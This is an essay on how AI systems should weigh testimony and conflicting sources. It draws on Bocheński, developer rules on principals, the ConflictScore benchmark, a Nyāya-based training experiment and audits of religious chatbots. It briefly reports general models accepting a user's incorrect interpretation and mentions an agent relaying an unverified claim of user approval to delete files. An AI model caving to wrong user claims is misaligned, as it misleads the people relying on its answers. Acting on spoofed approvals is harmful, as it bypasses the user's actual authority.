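Bocheński also claimed that if A is an authority for B, and B for C in the same field, then A is an authority for C. Rostalska objects that this often fails in life, because people choose their experts for many reasons, and two colleagues may prefer different doctors. Bocheński also held that nobody can be an authority for himself. He had forgotten being at a congress in Chicago that was recorded in his 1962 diary, but he maintained that the diary was no exception, because he was no longer exactly the same person as the one who knew. Rostalska thinks this makes too much of a lapse of memory, and she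 is right that forgetting an appointment doesn't turn a man into somebody else. Still, he learned from the entry much as he would have from another person's note. AI agents that save notes between sessions are often in the same position, because they read claims that they have no other record of having checked.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that rank the parties who may give their models instructions, but neither applies that ranking to what the models should believe.

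In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic names three kinds of principal whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though the order is not strict. By default, Claude should treat a user like a relatively trusted adult member of the public. Conversational inputs such as tool returns are not principals.

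The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* set out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, but a user or developer can delegate some to them, for instance by asking the model to follow the instructions in a file.

OpenAI gives the user no special standing on matters of fact. Its models should not change the facts in an answer to an objective question because of how the user phrased it. They should express uncertainty where a question goes beyond what they know. An operator has no general power over facts either. A library that builds an assistant may forbid it to discuss anything except the library, and the assistant should comply. If the library also tells the assistant that the library closes at 6, the assistant should believe this because libraries know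 their own hours.

Anthropic explicitly addresses one mixed case, in which another agent tells Claude that a user has approved some action, such as deleting a set of files. If that agent cannot approve the deletion itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that approval was given, and confirm it if the consequences are serious. The message is testimony about a command, so it can be false like any other testimony. This is a sensible limit on Bocheński's chain, since otherwise any agent could acquire a user's authority by claiming to pass it on.

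Anthropic also tells Claude to match its trust in a channel to how secure the channel is. A file that only Claude can write to is usually safer than one that users can edit. Security protects a note from tampering, but the note may have been wrong when Claude wrote it, or it may be out of date. If an agent saved "library closes at 8" last year, the library may have changed its hours since then.

### Reporting the conflict

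An agent doesn't always have to choose between conflicting sources. It can tell the user what each one claims and let her decide. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure how well models do this.

Their method splits an answer into single claims. A language model then compares each claim with each document separately and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. Older methods pool the documents, so that one supporting page is enough to pass a claim even if another page contradicts it. ConflictScore produces two numbers, and lower is better for both. One is the share of claims that have at least one document on each side. The other is the average, over all claims, of

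contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

If four of an answer's six claims have both supporting and contradicting documents, the first number is 0.67. A claim that every relevant document contradicts adds nothing to the first number, because no document supports it, but adds the maximum to the second.

A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, which favors qualified claims. For example, a page about severe allergies conflicts with "Everyone should get vaccinated" but not with "Most people should get vaccinated, with exceptions such as severe allergies."

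Liu and colleagues first tested whether the labels were right, using 2,293 examples from existing collections of conflicting documents. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected 90% of the conflicts and correctly found no conflict in 98% of the examples without one. They inspected 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the original collections, so the method's true accuracy may be somewhat higher.

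Three models then wrote short reports on 100 disputed topics, using documents that disagreed. The table shows the share of claims that had documents on both sides.

| Model | No mention of conflict | Told to hedge and consider all perspectives | Detailed rules on hedging and attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

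Instructions made almost no difference. The models may be at fault, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the measure. A careful report might attribute one view to one source and the opposite view to another. The method splits this into single claims, each of which can look one-sided, so the report scores badly even though it followed the rules. The scores therefore can't show how often these models hid a disagreement.

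Showing a model the detected conflicts was more useful. Four models received ten search results for each question in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and chose between two answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 84.9% of the time. An instruction to attend to the evidence raised this to 86.8%, and a second attempt after seeing the conflicts raised it to 89.0%. The other three models scored 0.8 to 1.2 points higher with the feedback than with the instruction alone. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt, which the instruction-only version did not include.

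Among the questions where the method found a conflict, Gemini had first answered 50 wrongly and 171 correctly. It corrected 37 of the wrong answers and changed 5 of the correct ones to wrong ones. One of the four models made the same kind of error on a question about chewing gum in Singapore. It first chose the correct answer, that only importing and selling gum are illegal, but switched after counting several authoritative-looking pages that described chewing it as illegal too.

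ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, so it doesn't distinguish a dispute between good sources from one between a good source and a bad one. Liu and colleagues tried having a model assess the documents' trustworthiness first, which raised one model's accuracy only from 85.03% to 85.19%. An agent that reports a conflict should therefore include any information that helps the user choose between the sources. For the library, it could tell the user that the page giving 6 p.m. changed on Monday, which may be why she saw the doors close at 7 last week. If a search for the shape of the Earth returns pages from a space agency and a flat-Earth society, the agent should simply answer the question.

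## AI systems built on Indian theories of knowledge

Some developers and scholars have begun to build Indian theories of knowledge into AI systems or to test systems with them. In the most detailed attempt, *Pramana*, Sathish (2026) trained two small language models to solve logic puzzles under six headings from Nyāya. Sathish hoped that models required to give a source for every claim would make fewer unfounded claims.

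### The six phases

1. **Doubt.** The model classifies what is uncertain, using the five grounds for doubt in the *Nyāya-sūtra*.
2. **Sources.** It lists what it knows by perception, inference, comparison and testimony.
3. **Five-part argument.** It argues for its answer in a fixed order.
4. **Counterfactual test.** It supposes that its answer is false and looks for a contradiction, which is a form of suppositional reasoning.
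5. **Fallacy check.** It goes through five kinds of fallacious reason.
6. **Conclusion.** It presents its answer either as definite knowledge or as a hypothesis that needs more evidence.

The five-part argument is the traditional way to present an inference to someone else. It starts with a thesis (the mountain is on fire) and a reason (because it is smoky), followed by a general rule with an example (wherever there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen). The speaker then applies the rule (this mountain is smoky) and repeats the thesis as a conclusion. Sathish requires both the rule and the example, so that the model can't base an inference on a single case or an abstract rule alone.

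### One solved puzzle

Alice, Bob and Carol each have one pet, and the pets are a cat, a dog and a fish. Alice does not have the dog, Bob has the cat, and Carol does not have the fish. The table summarizes the larger model's solution.

| Phase | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Doubt | There are conflicting possibilities about who has which pet |
| Sources: perception | The three clues |
| Sources: inference | Bob has the cat, so Alice must have the fish and Carol the dog |
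| Sources: comparison | This is a standard assignment problem |
| Sources: testimony | Someone who cannot have one item must have one of the remaining items |
| Five-part argument | The same answer, supported by the clues and by the rule about remaining items |
| Counterfactual test | Any other answer for Alice or Carol would contradict the clues |
| Fallacy check | "No" to all five |
| Conclusion | Alice has the fish, Bob the cat and Carol the dog; confidence is high |

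The answer is correct and passed Sathish's automatic format check, but the reasoning under the headings is weaker. The model labeled its doubt with a Sanskrit term for conflicting testimony, although the clues don't conflict. In the instructions, Sathish classifies a nearly identical puzzle as a case of shared features. The model also gives no example for its general rule, which depends on the unstated condition that everyone has exactly one pet. Without that condition, someone who can't have a dog might have no pet, yet the model found no deviating reason.

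In another puzzle, the smaller model was told that P implies Q and that Q is true. It concluded that P is true, the same mistake as inferring smoke from fire. When it reached a clue that P is false, it rejected the first clue instead of its own reasoning. It still gave the right truth values, and its output ended before the fallacy check.

### Training and results

Sathish prepared 20 solved puzzles for the smaller model, a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The larger model had 55 puzzles. It was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, already trained in written reasoning. Sathish kept a fifth of each set for monitoring, so the smaller model learned from 16 puzzles and the larger from 44. Training the larger model took 17 minutes and cost about 71 cents.

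Five of the 55 solutions contain deliberate mistakes, such as listing an inferred fact under perception. Sathish marked them for possible use in later training that contrasts good answers with bad ones. In this experiment, the model was trained to imitate the solutions it was given, so any of these five among the 44 used for training would have taught it to make the same mistake.

Sathish then gave each model ten test puzzles. To compare the models before and after training, Sathish ran a separate test that cut their outputs short.

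| Result | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as reported | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Correct answers among those with an individual score | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Answers in the required format | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct before training, short outputs | 0% | 40% |
| Correct after training, short outputs | 20% | 40% |

The perfect score for the larger model is doubtful. Sathish writes that a manual check covered all ten answers, but the individual results include scores for only the four that met the format. An appendix marks one of the other six as "unknown" because the output broke off. A breakdown by type of puzzle adds up to four correct answers out of ten. The published confidence interval, 51% to 100%, matches the result of a standard formula (Wilson's) for four out of four. For ten out of ten, the formula would give 72% to 100%.

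The comparison with the untrained models also shows little, because Sathish limited the outputs to 256 tokens (word fragments), while a full solution in this format takes about 3,200. The conclusion comes last, so the limit would usually have cut it off. Training may therefore have helped the larger model more than the equal scores of 40% suggest, but no comparison with full-length outputs shows that it did.

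It is unclear how much of the format the models learned from training. With short outputs, neither the trained nor the untrained models completed any answers in the format. In the full-length test, the prompt included a template with all six headings, which an untrained model might also have been able to fill in. The instructions clearly mattered, since Sathish's first training run, which lacked them, produced no answers in the right format, while a corrected run that included them produced both of its test answers in the format.

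Two of the ten test puzzles share identification numbers with puzzles in the training collection, so the models may have seen them before. The test can show that a small model sometimes fills in all six headings and reaches the right answer. Sathish did not train a comparison model on the same puzzles in another format, so we can't tell from the test whether the headings caused the right answer.

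These puzzles also could not test the main purpose of a theory of sources. Every clue is true by stipulation and every puzzle has a definite answer, so the models never had to choose between a good source and a bad one or report that the evidence was insufficient. Sathish planned to have another model grade the source labels but did not do so for the test answers.

Sathish's plans for further training include a reward that weights format at 30% and correctness of the answer at 25%. All else being equal, a well-formatted wrong answer would receive a higher reward than a badly formatted right one. It would be better to give correctness more weight than format, since a wrong answer may persuade readers more easily when it is organized into six sections.

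### How the categories differ from Nyāya

The four sources have their traditional names in Sathish's format, but three of them have different contents.

| Source | In Sathish's format | In Nyāya |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | "Bob has the cat", because the puzzle states it | Seeing Bob with his cat |
| Inference | Alice has the fish, because nothing else is left for her | Much the same |
| Comparison | This puzzle is like others of its type | Learning what a word refers to by recognising a likeness |
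| Testimony | Laws of logic and other general principles | "Bob has the cat", because a trustworthy speaker says so |

According to Nyāya, someone who reads that Bob has the cat perceives only the words. Solving the pet puzzle is like an example in the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, in which a person infers a solar eclipse from astronomical texts. In both cases, the reader takes information from a text and works out the rest. But Bob is imaginary, so nobody has knowledge of him as astronomers do of the sky, and the solver only supposes that he has the cat for the sake of the puzzle.

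Sathish's perception heading is useful because it separates what the model read from what it added. Under this heading, the model may list only what the problem states, in the same words or a close paraphrase, so a program can check the list against the original text. But "given in the text" would be a better name. If a user tells a chatbot that a bridge is open, and the chatbot files this under perception, it has no reason to ask how the user knows.

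Sathish also gives the sources phase a score of zero if any of the four sources is missing. Nyāya has no such rule. In Vātsyāyana's example, a man looking at his own hand needs only perception. A model that has to fill every heading will write something under each even if it contributes nothing to the solution, such as the remark that the pet puzzle is a standard one. Allowing "none" as an answer would make the labels more informative.

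Some of Sathish's definitions are wrong in ways that could affect training. Sathish describes inferring fire from smoke as reasoning from cause to effect, although smoke is the effect. The definitions also replace the counterbalanced reason, which is a reason opposed by an equally good one, with circular or irrelevant arguments. They therefore omit the fallacy most relevant to conflicting sources, though the prompt template still lists it by a later Sanskrit name.

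### A Balinese audit of a religious chatbot

The four sources can also help classify the mistakes of an existing system. Dana and Adnyana (2026), in *Uncovering Algorithmic Avidyā in Generative AI*, used them to audit Gita-GPT, a chatbot that answers religious questions with the help of the *Bhagavad Gītā*. *Avidyā* means ignorance. The researchers wrote 15 difficult prompts and compared the answers with Balinese authorities, such as palm-leaf manuscripts and the regulations of customary villages. They graded each answer "pass", "mixed" or "fail", and sorted the problems into four groups:

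- testimony, for invented or misused texts;
- perception, for ignoring the place, time and circumstances of a ritual;
- comparison, for misleading analogies;
- inference, for faulty reasoning about religious doctrine.

Their tables list 12 failures and 3 passes, but one failure appears under both comparison and inference, so they contain only 14 different cases.

The chatbot's clearest failure came when it was asked for the first verse of chapter 19 of the *Bhagavad Gītā*, which has only 18 chapters. It quoted a genuine verse from chapter 2 and attributed it to chapter 19. In Nyāya terms, this is a semblance of testimony, because real words are falsely attributed.

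Other failures depend on which authority applies. The chatbot told a surgeon in bloodstained clothes that a pure heart was enough to enter a temple. Balinese rules forbid this because blood makes a person ritually impure regardless of intent. Dana and Adnyana class the mistake as a failure of perception, but Nyāya philosophers would look for the fault in testimony, because people learn such rules from texts and priests and can't perceive them directly. The chatbot needed to ask where the temple was and then consult the local rules.

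The grading is inconsistent. Asked which text to follow when a widely used Hindu law book contradicts a Balinese manuscript, the chatbot recommended following one's conscience. This answer is marked as a pass in the table but described as a fatal failure in the discussion. The method section doesn't describe a comparison with another chatbot or a second person grading the answers, who might have caught the inconsistency.

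Dana and Adnyana conclude that generative AI is fundamentally incapable of passing on sacred knowledge. Fourteen cases from one chatbot are far too few to show this, especially as the same chatbot might do better with the Balinese texts in its context. Their practical proposal, which doesn't depend on this conclusion, is for developers to train a model on Balinese texts and have priests and scholars review its answers. This would help with local rules, but reviewers would still need to record whose tradition each answer follows.

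### Articul8's Sanskrit model

*AI to Bridge Sanskrit's Ancient Wisdom with Digital Generation* (Arul, 2026) reports that the Madras Sanskrit College and the company Articul8 launched a "Sanskrit Heritage Model and Platform" on 15 September 2026. The platform works with Sanskrit texts and lets users trace its responses to their sources. *With Laya, Sol, Articul8 puts language scholars at heart of heritage AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes the company's Sanskrit model, Laya, and its Tamil model, Sol, as attempts to combine linguistic rules with scholarly expertise.

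A system can work with Sanskrit without following an Indian theory of knowledge. The relevant feature is tracing responses to sources, because it lets readers judge each source. Readers also need to know whose interpretation they are getting. For instance, a link to a verse of the Upaniṣads would not show whether the model was following Madhva's reading or the Advaita one.

Hindustan Times also reports that Subramaniyan of Articul8 claims ChatGPT, Claude and other general-purpose models eventually accepted an incorrect interpretation. This is plausible, since Li and colleagues found that models often adopt a user's wrong answer. A fair comparison would have equally persistent users give Laya the same interpretation, and would also test whether each model accepts a correct interpretation it first rejected.

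### An experiment with conflicting sources

A better test of Sathish's idea would use problems in which the sources disagree and the researchers know the truth. Suppose a model has to report how many chairs are in a village hall. A booking sheet from March gives 80, but the caretaker writes that she counted 72 this morning. The researchers have set up the problem so that 72 is correct.

Each problem should have a second version with the same numbers and the same two sources. In the second version, the booking sheet records a count from this morning, the caretaker is repeating what a neighbour told her in March, and 80 is correct. A model that always accepts the user's number, or always accepts the document's, gets exactly one version right, so researchers should give credit only when a model solves both. Random guessing between the two numbers would solve 25% of the pairs.

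A model trained to label its sources might answer the first problem like this: "72. Testimony: the caretaker counted the chairs this morning. The booking sheet gives 80, but it dates from March." Researchers would need to compare several versions of one model to find out whether the labels help.

| Version | What it learns from | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Nothing new, but the prompt asks for source labels | Asking for labels is enough |
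| Plain | Correct answers with reasons, in ordinary prose | Any practice with such problems helps |
| Neutral headings | The same answers and reasons, under headings such as "Facts" and "Steps" | Orderly reasoning helps, whatever the headings |
| Nyāya labels | The same answers and reasons, with the user's word labelled as testimony | Labelling sources correctly helps |
| Sathish's labels | The same, but with the user's word labelled as perception | Any set of source labels helps |

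Researchers should train each version on the same number of problems, with example answers of about the same length. They should also train each version several times, because results from small training sets can vary by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 360 pairs per version. They would probably need fewer if every version answered the same pairs.

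The test problems should include faults that were absent from training. A model that has practised only with outdated documents may learn just to check dates, so the test could include a broken sensor or two websites that copied each other. Some problems should have sources that agree, to detect whether the model finds faults where there are none. Others should have too little evidence to settle the question, so that the correct response is that the answer is uncertain.

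Researchers can grade the labels separately by comparing them with a log of what each source supplied. They should also change what the cited source says and run the problem again. If the caretaker now reports 75 but the model still answers 72 and cites her, her message didn't produce the answer.

If the Nyāya labels do no better than the neutral headings, orderly reasoning probably explains any improvement over plain prose. If the labels are correct but the answers are wrong, the model may be able to identify its sources without using that information to choose between them. The comparison with Sathish's labels tests the disagreement about perception. If Nyāya's distinction matters, the model that learned to treat what a user says as perception should do worse when the user is wrong.
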